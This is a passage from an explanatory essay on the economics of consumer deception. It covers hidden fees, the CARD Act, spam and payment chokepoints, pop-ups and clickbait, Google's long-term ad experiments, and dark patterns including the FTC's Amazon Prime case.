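But if the account is worth only $50 to customers and costs $60 to run, no bank can sell it honestly at a profit. So no bank gains by exposing the charges, however many banks there are. Informed customers don't help either, since they avoid the product and put no pressure on its price. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that deception is most secure in markets for products that people would be better off without.

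A better alternative can protect a bad product in the same way. If informed customers would switch to another product that competition forces firms to sell at cost, a firm earns nothing from the customers it informs about the bad product's charges. The Chicago druggist who warned customers against patent medicines had much the same problem.

Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds. An index fund follows the market and charges little, while an active fund's manager picks investments and charges more. In one survey of 2,000 investors, only 18.9% could give any estimate of their largest fund's expenses. The number of active funds in the United States rose from 426 in 1975, just before cheap index funds appeared, to 7,223 in 2012. If active funds are worse for investors after fees, as many researchers think, we would expect cheap competitors to have driven them out. Vanguard, which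 specializes in index funds, has tried for decades to explain the difference to investors. But its margins are low, and it spent only $8 million on advertising in 1999, when it managed $442 billion.

Some economists dispute that active funds are worse. Heidhues and colleagues reply that managers of a good-value active fund could win investors by cutting the fee slightly and explaining why fees matter, but that funds do not do this. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because funds might also keep quiet if teaching investors about fees is expensive. Heidhues and colleagues themselves find that such costs make it easier for deception to persist, including for good products.

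### Charges worth inventing

*Exploitative Innovation*, a companion article by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016), examines why a firm would spend money inventing a hidden charge that its rivals can copy. A hotel wouldn't, because once every hotel had copied the charge, competition would lower room prices by the same amount. A firm in such a market profits only from charges that others can't copy, which may be why printer makers patented features of their cartridges.

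The result is different if the visible price can't fall. Suppose two banks offer the $70 account, and one invents another $5 charge. Even if the other copies it immediately, both earn $5 more per customer. If the first bank instead made the account worth $5 more and the other copied that, neither would gain, because they would have the same customers at the same price.

A larger improvement could even hurt the banks. If the account became worth $85, a bank could earn $25 per customer by selling it honestly, more than the $20 it gets from half of a deceptive market. One bank would then expose the charges, and competition would wipe out both banks' profits. A new hidden charge has the opposite effect. If five banks had $100 in hidden charges, they would not keep quiet, because each would earn $8 that way and could earn $10 by being honest. Raising the charges to $120 would increase each bank's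 profit from keeping quiet to $12, enough to keep the charges hidden. A bank that invents a new charge therefore has a reason to teach it to its rivals, since a rival that is bad at exploiting customers is the most likely to warn them.

Heidhues and colleagues cite credit-card issuers as evidence. Issuers quickly copied one another's teaser rates and complicated fees, and many bought detailed reports on each other's practices from a data service called Argus. Hotels could have invented similar charges for cancellations and changes but seemed less interested. The comparison fits the theory, though Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge other plausible explanations. Their model allows only one firm to innovate, so it does not show how quickly such charges would spread through an industry.

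### What the models leave out

All three articles assume that firms choose their prices once, so a hotel can't build the reputation for fair dealing that Klein and Leffler relied on. Gabaix and Laibson mention Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff's suggestion that managers who charge high add-on prices are themselves short-sighted, and would earn more in the long run if they charged less and became known for it.

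The hotel example also assumes that everyone needs a room. But some people who buy a $50 printer would not have bought one if they had known what the ink would cost. A printer maker that publicized the cost of ink would lose those customers altogether, which gives it another reason to keep quiet. Firms would be even less willing to warn customers if a warning made people suspicious only of the firm that gave it.

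The model also omits some factors that favour honesty. Hotels differ in their extras, and one with unusually good parking has a reason to advertise it. Consumer magazines can expose fees because they sell information and do not need to win the hotel's customers. Gabaix and Laibson doubt that such magazines are enough, since non-profit publishers may lack money and commercial ones can have bad incentives. Personal-finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend active investing, which gives readers a reason to buy the next issue.

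Add-ons can be expensive even when buyers aren't naive, because comparing their prices takes effort or because they let firms charge more to customers who are willing to spend more. Neither reason explains why some firms hide a price they could easily publish. Gabaix and Laibson propose calculating α*p̄*/*e* for many markets to test directly whether firms hide prices more where this ratio is high. They don't run the test, and α and *e* would be hard to measure.

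Gabaix and Laibson are also cautious about remedies. They warn that limits on mark-ups, such as Singapore's limit on what hotels can add to the cost of a phone call, often do more harm than good. They report that disclosure laws for credit cards and mortgages have had mixed results. A few years later, Congress tried both limits and disclosure on credit cards.

### The CARD Act

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act became law in May 2009. From February 2010, card issuers could charge customers for exceeding their credit limit only if they had agreed to this in advance. Issuers also had to put payments towards the debt with the highest interest rate first, which ended the practice that Gabaix and Laibson had described at Chase. From August 2010, the usual maximum late fee was $25, or $35 if one of the previous six payments had also been late.

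Critics compared this to Whac-A-Mole, saying banks would replace each lost fee with another charge. The hotel model partly supports them. If a law capped the extras at $8 in the 75% case, nobody would bother to avoid them, and the price of a room would rise from $85 to $92, so every guest would pay $100 in total. Naive guests would save $5 each, but hotels would collect as much per guest as before.

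*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 160 million accounts at the eight largest U.S. card-issuing banks. The Act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which the same banks issued in much the same way. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the change in fees on small-business cards from the change on consumer cards to remove the effects of the recession and recovery. Fees on the two kinds of card had moved together before the Act.

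On accounts whose holders had credit scores below 660, roughly the bottom 30%, total fees fell by 5.3 percentage points, from 14.7% of the balance owed, a saving of about $58 per account per year. The drop was 0.5 points for people with higher scores, who had paid much less in fees to begin with. Across all accounts, cardholders saved 1.6% of balances a year. Agarwal and colleagues apply this rate to the $744 billion that Americans owed on credit cards in early 2010 and estimate total savings of $11.9 billion a year.

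Fees for exceeding the credit limit almost disappeared, mainly because banks kept approving over-limit purchases but stopped charging for them. Customers paid late about as often as before, but the usual late fee fell from $40 to $25. That saving later shrank as customers who paid late repeatedly became liable for a $35 fee.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether banks made up for the lost fees by collecting more interest from cardholders with credit scores below 660, the group whose fees fell most. Their best estimate of this offset is about zero, and they rule out, with 95% confidence, an offset of more than 61% of the lost fees. The banks therefore did not recover all the lost fees through interest in the period studied, but they may have recovered a substantial part. Agarwal and colleagues also found no rise in other fees and no sign that banks cut credit limits. Their estimate for the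 number of new accounts was too imprecise to show whether banks had become less willing to issue cards.

If banks had recovered the money by raising interest on both consumer and small-business cards, the comparison would have missed it, because it subtracts one change from the other. Banks might also have held back from recovering the money for fear of further regulation, but Agarwal and colleagues think this unlikely, because the industry's main lobby group was telling regulators that the Act had already made credit more expensive. Their data end in December 2011, too early to show whether banks later invented new fees, as the work on exploitative innovation suggests they would.

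The lack of a detected offset suggests that card issuers had not been passing all their fee income on to customers. Before the Act, cardholders with credit scores below 620 paid more in fees than in interest. Despite heavy defaults, they were the banks' most profitable group, with annual profits of 7.9% of balances. Hotels that only break even have to raise room prices if they lose their fees, but a bank with profits like these can absorb the lost income. This fits the model in which visible prices can't fall far enough to offset the fees, though competition that was weak for other reasons would produce the same pattern.

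The Act's disclosure rule had much less effect than its fee limits. It required monthly statements to show how much interest a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months instead of making only the minimum payments. The share of account holders who paid at roughly the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether these people would otherwise have paid less or more. Even if all of them would otherwise have paid nothing that month, the rule would have saved at most $57 million a year in interest, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved. Many customers may never have seen the notice, since those who banked online often had to open a copy of the full statement to find it. Later fee-display rules are meant to show buyers the full price before they commit to a purchase.

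## Spam, pop-ups and clickbait, 1998 to 2018

Spam, or unsolicited bulk e-mail, mostly harms people who buy nothing, whereas a hidden fee harms the customers who pay it. Recipients spend time deleting spam, and e-mail companies spend money blocking it. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. By these estimates, each dollar of sales cost other people about $100.

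A spammer has no reason to take that $100 into account. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a website that shows one more pop-up advertisement earns a fraction of a cent and annoys a reader whose patience every other site also depends on. A publisher that writes a misleading headline gets the click, and readers trust all headlines slightly less. A publisher that avoids misleading headlines gives up income and still loses readers' trust when others use them.

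### 350 million e-mails and 28 sales

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured the returns on spam from inside a spam operation. Criminals controlled the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers, by sending orders through relay machines. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the outgoing e-mails, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy recorded who tried to buy but collected no card details.

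In 26 days, Storm addressed almost 350 million of these e-mails. About 10,500 people visited the pharmacy and 28 tried to buy something, nearly always a "male-enhancement" product. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88, or about $7.80 per million e-mails. Posting that many letters at $250 per thousand, the low end of the range that Kanich and colleagues quote for direct mail, would have cost $87.5 million.

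Spam was still too expensive for some merchants. Botnet owners reportedly charged a little under $80 per million e-mails, so a merchant who hired a botnet for this campaign would have spent more than $25,000. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid almost nothing for each extra message. They estimate that the whole botnet could have brought in about $3.5 million a year this way, but warn that the figure is based on only 28 sales.

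Storm also sent roughly 120 million e-mails disguised as electronic postcards or April Fool's jokes, which invited people to run a program that would infect their computers. People ran the researchers' harmless substitute on 541 computers, or about one for every 220,000 e-mails. The pharmacy e-mails produced one sale for every 12.5 million sent, although running a free program is a smaller step than spending $100.

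The postcards were plainly manipulative, but the pharmacy's buyers may have got what they wanted, which helps explain why spam lasted. The people it annoyed were not customers, so the senders lost no sales by annoying them.

### The CAN-SPAM Act and mail filters

The U.S. CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 banned false sender details and deceptive subject lines, and required commercial e-mails to include a postal address and a working way to opt out. It did not require senders to get permission before writing. A company that cared about its reputation could comply at little expense. The owners of the Storm botnet were already breaking into other people's computers, so another law was unlikely to deter them. Four years after the Act took effect, Kanich and colleagues cited an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day. There might have been more without the Act, but it did not stop the trade.

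Filters did much more for the people who had them. Early filters followed rules that someone had written by hand, such as blocking any message with "free money" in the subject line. A learned filter works out its own rules from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. In a simple version, it counts how often each word appears in the two piles and calculates

odds that a message is spam = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × …

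where each *r* is a word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. If "Viagra" appears in 5% of spam and 0.01% of legitimate mail, its *r* is 500. If "Tuesday" appears in 0.2% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, its *r* is 1/10. A message with both words has odds of 50 to 1, or a 98% chance of being spam. Losing a real message is worse than seeing an unwanted one, so a cautious filter might require 99% and let this one through.

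Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists to see what got past real filters. Gmail put about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy e-mails in the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000, and Hotmail none. But these three services hosted only about a sixth of the addresses Storm targeted, and many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective protection.

Spammers also adapted. Storm assembled each message from templates and word lists, so that a filter would not receive the same text twice. Messages also cost so little that a spammer could send more of them. If a filter stops 90% of spam, sending ten times as much puts the same amount in people's inboxes as if there were no filter. Filters therefore protected the people who used them but gave spammers a reason to send more to everyone.

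### Following the payments

Spammers needed more than e-mail to make a sale. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced the sale behind one message offering Viagra in October 2010. A Russian company had registered the web address, a computer in Brazil supplied the shop's pages, and the payment page came from Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

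Levchenko and colleagues collected almost a billion spam links over three months and placed more than 100 orders to find out which of the services spammers relied on would be hardest to replace. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and servers were cheap and plentiful. But few banks would knowingly accept card payments for the drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software that the spam advertised, and opening a new account took days or weeks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of these goods in the study.

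Brand owners soon began to exploit this weakness. A software maker could buy a counterfeit copy of its own product and report the sale to Visa, which would identify the seller's bank and threaten it with fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sellers of drugs and software for two years, made 429 successful purchases, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. With few exceptions, a seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

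McCoy and colleagues then checked what happened when they next tried to buy from the same seller, and compared these cases with accounts that had fallen out of use without a known complaint.

| Next purchase from the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

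Complaints mostly made sellers change banks. The difference in the last row is too small to mean much with 48 accounts. But changing banks was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller whose account closed would probably lose that money, often more than $1 million.

The software sellers fared worst. Of the 16 accounts that were complained about, 6 had no successful purchase after the complaint, compared with 8 of the 44 that were not. The numbers are small, but the sellers' own announcements support them. One large manufacturer had targeted every software seller and every new account they opened. In November 2011, a seller called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. Two sellers kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products, which left it no grounds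 to complain.

Drug sellers had more ways to adapt. Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to avoid trademark complaints. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. About 10% of drug transactions carried a false category in 2010, and close to 70% did in the last two months of the study. A few sellers demanded photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, which also drove away real customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

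McCoy and colleagues measured whether sellers could take payments, not how much spam people received. The method also depended on brand owners, who wanted to stop counterfeits and had the legal standing to complain. Spam recipients had no such standing, so a seller of lawful goods could annoy millions of people without risking its bank account.

### Pop-ups and the browsers

Pop-up advertisements, which open in a new window over the page, appeared in the late 1990s. Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote the code for one of the first at the web-hosting company Tripod, has said that the separate window was meant to keep advertisements apart from page content after a car maker objected to finding its advertisement on a page about sex.

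Readers disliked pop-ups, but sites still earned money when a reader closed one, because the reader had already seen it. Browser makers competed for the same readers and earned little from other companies' pop-ups, so they began blocking them. Opera and Mozilla offered blocking in the early 2000s, and in August 2004 Microsoft turned it on by default in Internet Explorer, then by far the most popular browser. Browsers usually let a page open a new window only if the user had clicked on something. Advertisers responded with boxes that covered the text from inside the page, which this rule could not block.

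In February 2018, Google's Chrome went further and began removing all advertisements from sites that repeatedly showed certain kinds, including pop-ups, autoplaying videos with sound, and full-page advertisements with a countdown. An industry group that included Google had chosen these formats by surveying users. Sites got a warning and 30 days to change. Google said 42% of the failing sites had fixed their problems before the filter started.

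A site lost much more by having all its advertisements removed than it gained from one more pop-up. Google also had an interest of its own, because people fed up with the worst advertisements might install software that blocked every advertisement, including the ones Google sold. Unlike an ordinary website, Google was large enough to lose noticeably from other companies' bad behaviour.

### Facebook and clickbait

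Clickbait headlines withhold or exaggerate a story's point. Upworthy, a website that collected uplifting videos, was known for them, and its editors wrote as many as 25 headlines for a story before testing the best ones on readers. A click doesn't show whether the headline described a good story or misled the reader about a bad one.

In August 2014, Facebook announced that it would show fewer links that users clicked and then quickly left, or clicked often but rarely liked, shared or discussed. YouTube had already moved from counting clicks to counting watch time. In 2016, Facebook added a classifier that it compared to a spam filter. The classifier was trained on tens of thousands of headlines and looked for phrases common in clickbait and rare elsewhere. Publishers that consistently posted clickbait lost reach and could regain it by stopping.

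Some publishers changed. By 2015, Upworthy was moving towards original stories, and one of its founders had apologized for the style it made popular. Others asked for the response that Facebook now rewarded, with posts such as "Like this if you love your sister". Such posts made likes as poor a measure as clicks had been, though they didn't mislead anyone about a story. Facebook started demoting "engagement bait" in December 2017. It said that people were seeing less clickbait, but gave no figure to show how much of the problem had only changed form.

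### What Google learned from longer tests

Google's search business gave it a reason to restrain its own advertising. People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements in general, an effect that researchers at Google call "ads blindness". Good advertisements have the opposite effect.

A short A/B test can miss this. Suppose a search engine shows more advertisements and revenue immediately rises by 20%. Users gradually become less willing to click, and their click rate eventually falls by 25%. Revenue then settles at 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, or 10% below its starting level. If the click rate approaches its final level exponentially, with a time constant of eight weeks, revenue is still 16% up after one week and 1% up after eight. A company that stops the test after a week will adopt a change that eventually reduces its revenue.

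Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running the test for longer is not enough. The immediate effect of a change drifts with the season and with other updates, and even a small drift can hide what users have learned. One of Google's two solutions was to run the test for months and then show both groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups had seen before.

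The other method gave results during the test. Google compared users who saw the new version every day with users it picked at random to see it only for that day. Both groups saw the same kind of page, so the difference again came from experience. In tests of ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, each group's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve.

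Google changed its advertising as a result. In 2011, it altered the auction that decides which advertisements appear, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. Over two years, it also cut the number of search advertisements on phones by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on Google's search advertising, say this was good for both users and the business.

Pandora, an internet radio service, ran an even longer test between 2014 and 2016. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov described it in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018). They assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups for 21 months and varied how often advertisements interrupted the music and how many played each time. The group with the most advertisements heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Listening fell steadily as the number of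 advertisements per hour rose, and the effect after 21 months was three times what a one-month test would have found.

A short test can even show the opposite of a change's long-term effect. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. The number of searches rises at first because people have to search again to find what they want, but then some of them stop using the service. Facebook later found a similar reversal when it sent people fewer notifications.

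### Who can afford to wait

Market position probably made Google's restraint easier. Suppose removing an advertisement costs a site $1 today but makes its readers more willing to click on advertisements everywhere, which is worth $3 over the next year. A company that shows those readers all their advertisements collects the whole $3, while a site that shows them 1% collects three cents. Google was much closer to the first position, since most people did nearly all their searching there. Unlike many publishers, it also had large profits to support it while it waited for the gains.

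Neither study tests this explanation, and Pandora's case complicates it, because the company ran the longer experiment despite having strong rivals and losing money. However, measuring the long-run losses from advertising is different from giving up revenue to avoid them. Heavier advertising also persuaded some Pandora listeners to pay for the ad-free version, which offset some of the income lost when people listened less.

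Longer tests restrain a company only when users eventually respond in a way that it measures, as when Google's users clicked less and Pandora's listened less. If people never connect a harm with its source, as with a forgotten subscription, a test could run for years and still favour the harmful version. Hohnhold and colleagues could use the quality of advertisements to predict how users would respond to many changes in advertising, but they found changes to page design much harder to model.

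## Dark patterns and the tests that spread them, 2010 to 2022

Harry Brignull proposed the term "dark patterns" in July 2010, while preparing a conference talk, and asked readers of his blog for examples. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, pointed out that designers had a word, "antipatterns", for designs that were bad through laziness or error, but none for designs carefully made to trick people. His examples included airlines that put insurance in a customer's basket, and mailing lists that let people unsubscribe only after logging in with a password they had long forgotten. He wanted examples of tricks that respectable companies used, not outright scams.

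Most dark patterns hide part of a choice, obstruct it, make it in advance or put pressure on the person making it. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), a survey of shopping websites, recorded all four kinds. One florist hid a $2.99 "care and handling" charge until the last step of the checkout. A sporting-goods shop sold a membership online but made members phone to cancel it. Another florist preselected its most expensive bouquet. Other shops pressured buyers with countdown timers or with buttons that made refusing a discount look foolish.

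In each case the customer could still get what they wanted with some attention or effort, which is partly why such designs last. In his 2011 article *Dark Patterns* for the web-design magazine *A List Apart*, Brignull explained that a shopper who notices a small extra fee will rarely start again at another shop's checkout to avoid it.

### How a test selects a trick

The same article compares three ways of asking customers whether they want marketing e-mails. One form has clearly labelled boxes that start unticked. Another makes people answer yes or no before they can continue. The last has two boxes, and only the first label contains a double negative, so people agree to some marketing whether they tick both boxes or neither. Brignull expected this confusing form to collect the most permissions and therefore win an A/B test.

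A company can adopt a confusing design without anyone intending to confuse customers. Suppose a shop offers a free trial of a delivery membership at checkout, and 4,000 of every 100,000 shoppers press a button labelled "Start free trial". A designer thinks people care more about delivery than about trials, so she proposes "Get free delivery" instead. The company tests each label on 100,000 shoppers, and hers gets 4,600 sign-ups, 3,700 from people who understood the offer and 900 from people who thought they were choosing a delivery speed. The new label attracts fewer willing members, but the test counts only button presses, so it shows a 15% improvement and the designer reasonably concludes that her label was clearer.

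Her label becomes the baseline for later tests. If a colleague reads the complaints six months later and proposes the old label, the test shows a 13% loss. By then, managers may have included the extra members in next year's targets. Brignull noted that some companies adopt dark patterns by mistake and then get used to the income, and no manager wants to be the one whose "improvements" made profits drop.

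### How common the designs were

Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that behaved like a shopper on about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites. It opened product pages, put items in the basket and went to the checkout, saving text along the way. Software grouped similar text, and the researchers read through the groups to find dark patterns. They found 1,818 on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites visited. To look for false claims, they had the program revisit sites every four hours for five days, and they read the code that produced some of the messages.

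| Design | Number found | Number shown to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stock message | 632 | 17 |
| Countdown timer | 393 | 157 |
| Message about other shoppers' activity | 313 | 29 |
| Refusal worded to shame the customer | 169 | not applicable |
| Subscription that is hard to cancel | 31 | not applicable |
| Subscription presented as a single payment or free trial | 14 | not applicable |
| Item added to the basket without asking | 7 | not applicable |
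| Charge revealed just before payment | 5 | not applicable |

The 11% figure is partly an undercount, because the program analysed only text and did not test cancellation. It would have missed a pale grey "decline" link, for example, and most obstacles to cancelling. But the figure also includes messages that may have been true and useful, such as a notice that only two pairs of shoes are left. Mathur and colleagues confirmed deception on 183 sites, fewer than 2% of the total. The true number of deceptive sites is probably higher, because they could not check messages that a shop's own servers generated.

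Some shops bought these features ready-made. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 companies that supplied messages about other shoppers' activity, and found their code on 1,066 of the shopping sites. Many of the companies also sold countdown timers or low-stock messages. Two openly advertised that they could invent orders, one of them on a page titled "Fake it till you make it". The most widely used supplier, Beeketing, had code on 406 of the sites. The e-commerce company Shopify temporarily removed one of Beeketing's plug-ins during a crackdown on deception.

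Suppliers of plug-ins that contain dark patterns matter because few shops can run good tests of their own. By the usual statistical standards, a shop needs about 155,000 visitors to each version to distinguish a sign-up rate of 4% from one of 4.2%. A small shop can install a plug-in and get these designs without learning whether they work or why.

### What the designs do to sales

Companies rarely publish their tests, so Luguri and Strahilevitz ran their own for *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2019). They recruited 1,963 American adults for a survey about privacy. At the end, the researchers told all the participants that they had enrolled them in identity-theft protection, which would be free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The enrollment was fake, but participants learned this only afterwards.

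One group could click "Accept" or "Decline" to answer the offer of the plan. A second group saw mild dark patterns, starting with a screen that offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", already selected, or "Other options". People who chose "Other options" had to state that they did not want to protect their data, then give a reason for declining. A third group saw aggressive dark patterns, which also included as many as three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second wait, and a confusing question in which "No, cancel" meant accepting the plan.

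| Group | Accepted the plan | Average annoyance (1 to 7) | Left during the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11.3% | 2.96 | not applicable |
| Mild | 25.8% | 3.05 | 9 people |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 3.94 | 65 people |

The acceptance rates leave out people who quit. If quitting counts as declining, the aggressive group's rate falls to 37%, still more than three times the first group's. Most acceptances came on the opening screen, so much of the effect came from the default and the missing "Decline" button. Tripling the monthly price made no significant difference to acceptance, though the six free months may have made that price seem remote.

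Education had no significant effect on who accepted the plan when people had a straightforward choice. Under mild dark patterns, less educated people were more likely to accept, even after Luguri and Strahilevitz controlled for income. Under aggressive dark patterns, this difference disappeared after they controlled for income.

Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that mild dark patterns are more worrying than aggressive ones, because they more than doubled acceptance with little backlash. People in the mild group were, however, less interested in taking part in another study by the same researchers. In the aggressive group, the extra annoyance came from people who refused despite the obstacles. Those who gave in were no more annoyed than people who had accepted after a plain choice. A company that surveyed only its subscribers would therefore have missed the extra annoyance.

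The participants never entered a card number, and the experiment ended before they would have been billed. It measured clicks, as a company's own A/B test would, but did not measure how many people would have cancelled later.

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on real purchases at the ticket-resale website StubHub. In 2015, StubHub randomly divided millions of visitors into a group that saw prices with fees included from the start and a group that saw the fees only at checkout. The second group spent about 21% more and was about 14% more likely to buy. They also chose more expensive tickets, and even experienced customers were affected. Every buyer saw the full price before paying, but those who saw the fees late had already picked their seats and had to go back to compare the total with other tickets. StubHub adopted the late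 display for everyone.

### Amazon Prime

In 2023, the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, a membership that includes fast delivery and video streaming. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) quotes many of Amazon's internal documents at length, though it gives only one side's account and the public version omits many figures.

The FTC alleged that Amazon interrupted shoppers on their way to checkout with a large orange button, which in 2018 read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a Prime trial that renewed automatically at full price. To refuse, shoppers had to find a less prominent link, which for years said they did not want fast, free shipping. The price and renewal terms were in small print.

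Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks. From 2016 until about April 2023, cancelling on a computer took at least six clicks across four pages with 15 options, a process Amazon called "Iliad". A member first had to find the Prime page and open a menu, where a button labelled "End Membership" only opened another page. That page showed the benefits the member had used, and the next offered other payment plans and discounts. Two of the five buttons on the last page ended the membership, one immediately and one at the next billing date. The others kept it, paused it or set a reminder. According to the FTC, Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented. Amazon staff reported that some members left partway through, believing they had cancelled.

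Amazon's researchers had been studying accidental Prime sign-ups since 2016, and in 2018 they tested clearer designs on a small share of customers. In these designs, the button mentioned a 30-day trial, the refusal said "No Thanks", and the price appeared outside the small print. The FTC says these changes reduced sign-ups. At a meeting that September, executives discussed how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The department that ran Prime, which Amazon judged largely by its number of subscribers, opposed the changes and got its way. The design department, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, had supported them.

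The argument resumed in 2019, when a senior executive told staff to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020, Amazon introduced clearer designs across the United States. Subscriptions fell, Prime was on course to miss its financial goals, and executives reversed the changes that December. According to one internal document from 2020, Amazon's experiments used the existing sign-up pages as their baseline, so any clearer page looked like a loss. According to another, Amazon repeatedly gave low priority to projects to improve clarity because they reduced membership.

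A fall in sign-ups doesn't show how many people had been joining by accident. Some people might have enjoyed Prime but turned away when they saw the price. Amazon's surveys of people who cancelled show that some had never meant to join, though the public complaint doesn't include the number. The FTC also says that one executive defended the designs by arguing that people who joined unknowingly would see how good the service was and stay.

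In March 2021, the FTC formally demanded information from Amazon, and in May Amazon decided to change both processes. Amazon began shortening Iliad in the European Union that spring, but did not substantially change it in the United States for another two years.

Amazon called the claims "false on the facts and the law" in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *Amazon tricked millions into renewing Prime subscriptions, FTC lawsuit claims*. On 17 September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all of Prime's terms. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports that he left a jury to decide whether the rest of the disputed conduct was illegal. The trial began on 22 September, and the parties settled on its fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict, according to the law firm Goodwin's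 summary, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The total is about a tenth of what the FTC said Prime earned in membership fees each year. The FTC estimated that unwanted sign-ups or delayed cancellations had affected 35 million people. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025) states that Amazon and two executives neither admitted nor denied the allegations, except as specifically stated in the order. Amazon maintained that it had always followed the law.

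The order requires a clear way to decline Prime, a sign-up button that mentions the membership, and a price on the sign-up page. These resemble changes that the FTC says Amazon made in September 2020 and then undid.

### Competition or market power

The FTC's account of Prime contains little evidence that competition forced Amazon to use unclear designs. The reasons it quotes for keeping them concern Amazon's own targets for Prime. An executive did ask in 2021 how competitors handled sign-ups and cancellations, but the Iliad cancellation process was then about five years old, and the FTC says the purpose was to see whether competitors were worse.

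The legal scholars Gregory Day and Abbey Stemler instead blamed a lack of competition. In *Are Dark Patterns Anticompetitive?* (2020), they argued that manipulation helps online platforms take money and data from users and build market power without offering a better product, and that antitrust law should treat it as a harm to competition. If Day and Stemler are right, more competition should reduce manipulation, whereas Hanson and Kysar expected competition to force companies to manipulate.

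Research on phone apps partly supports Day and Stemler. In *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Patrick Schulte examined more than a million apps in Google's store and found that market power and data collection tended to go together. But an app can collect data without manipulating people, and a leading app may ask for more data because it has more features.

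Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns more often on popular shopping sites, but a popular shop can still have many strong rivals. Sites with more visitors can also run more precise tests, which might explain the finding. The survey covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether shops became popular before or after they adopted the designs.

Better evidence would come from tracking how designs change as competition changes. If competition causes dark patterns, they should spread when new rivals enter a market, and a company that drops them while its rivals keep them should lose willing customers to those rivals. If market power causes them, they should spread when rivals merge or close, and a company that drops them should lose income from people it had trapped but few customers who wanted the service. Amazon's tests can't separate these explanations because they recorded how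 many people joined Prime, but not where the people who didn't join went.

StubHub, the largest ticket reseller at the time, started showing full prices in early 2014, while many competitors still added their fees at checkout. Speakers at a 2019 FTC workshop on ticket sales said StubHub lost market share because customers thought its tickets were more expensive, and that it dropped the policy for this reason. This fits the theory of hidden fees, which predicts that sellers who show full prices lose customers when enough buyers look only at the first price.

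Hotels.com, a travel-booking site, made a similar change in late 2010 and kept it at least long enough to win several customer-service awards. Brignull cites this as proof that a company can stop using dark patterns. The awards do not show whether the site gained or lost bookings.

The StubHub case suggests that competition can make it expensive to give up a dark pattern, at least where customers compare advertised prices. There is much less evidence of this for obstacles to cancellation, which customers rarely see until they have joined.

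## Laws against dark patterns and what followed, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, governments in Europe and the United States have tried to use laws to restrict dark patterns in cookie banners, advertised prices and subscriptions. When a law bans a dark pattern, a company can give it up without being at a disadvantage, provided that its rivals also obey the law and don't find another design with the same effect.

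### Cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Advertisers use cookies to recognize people across sites. EU law has required consent for most cookies since 2009, but many sites announced that anyone who kept reading had agreed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, defined consent more strictly, requiring people to give it freely, for a specific purpose, and through a clear action. In October 2019, the EU's highest court confirmed that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

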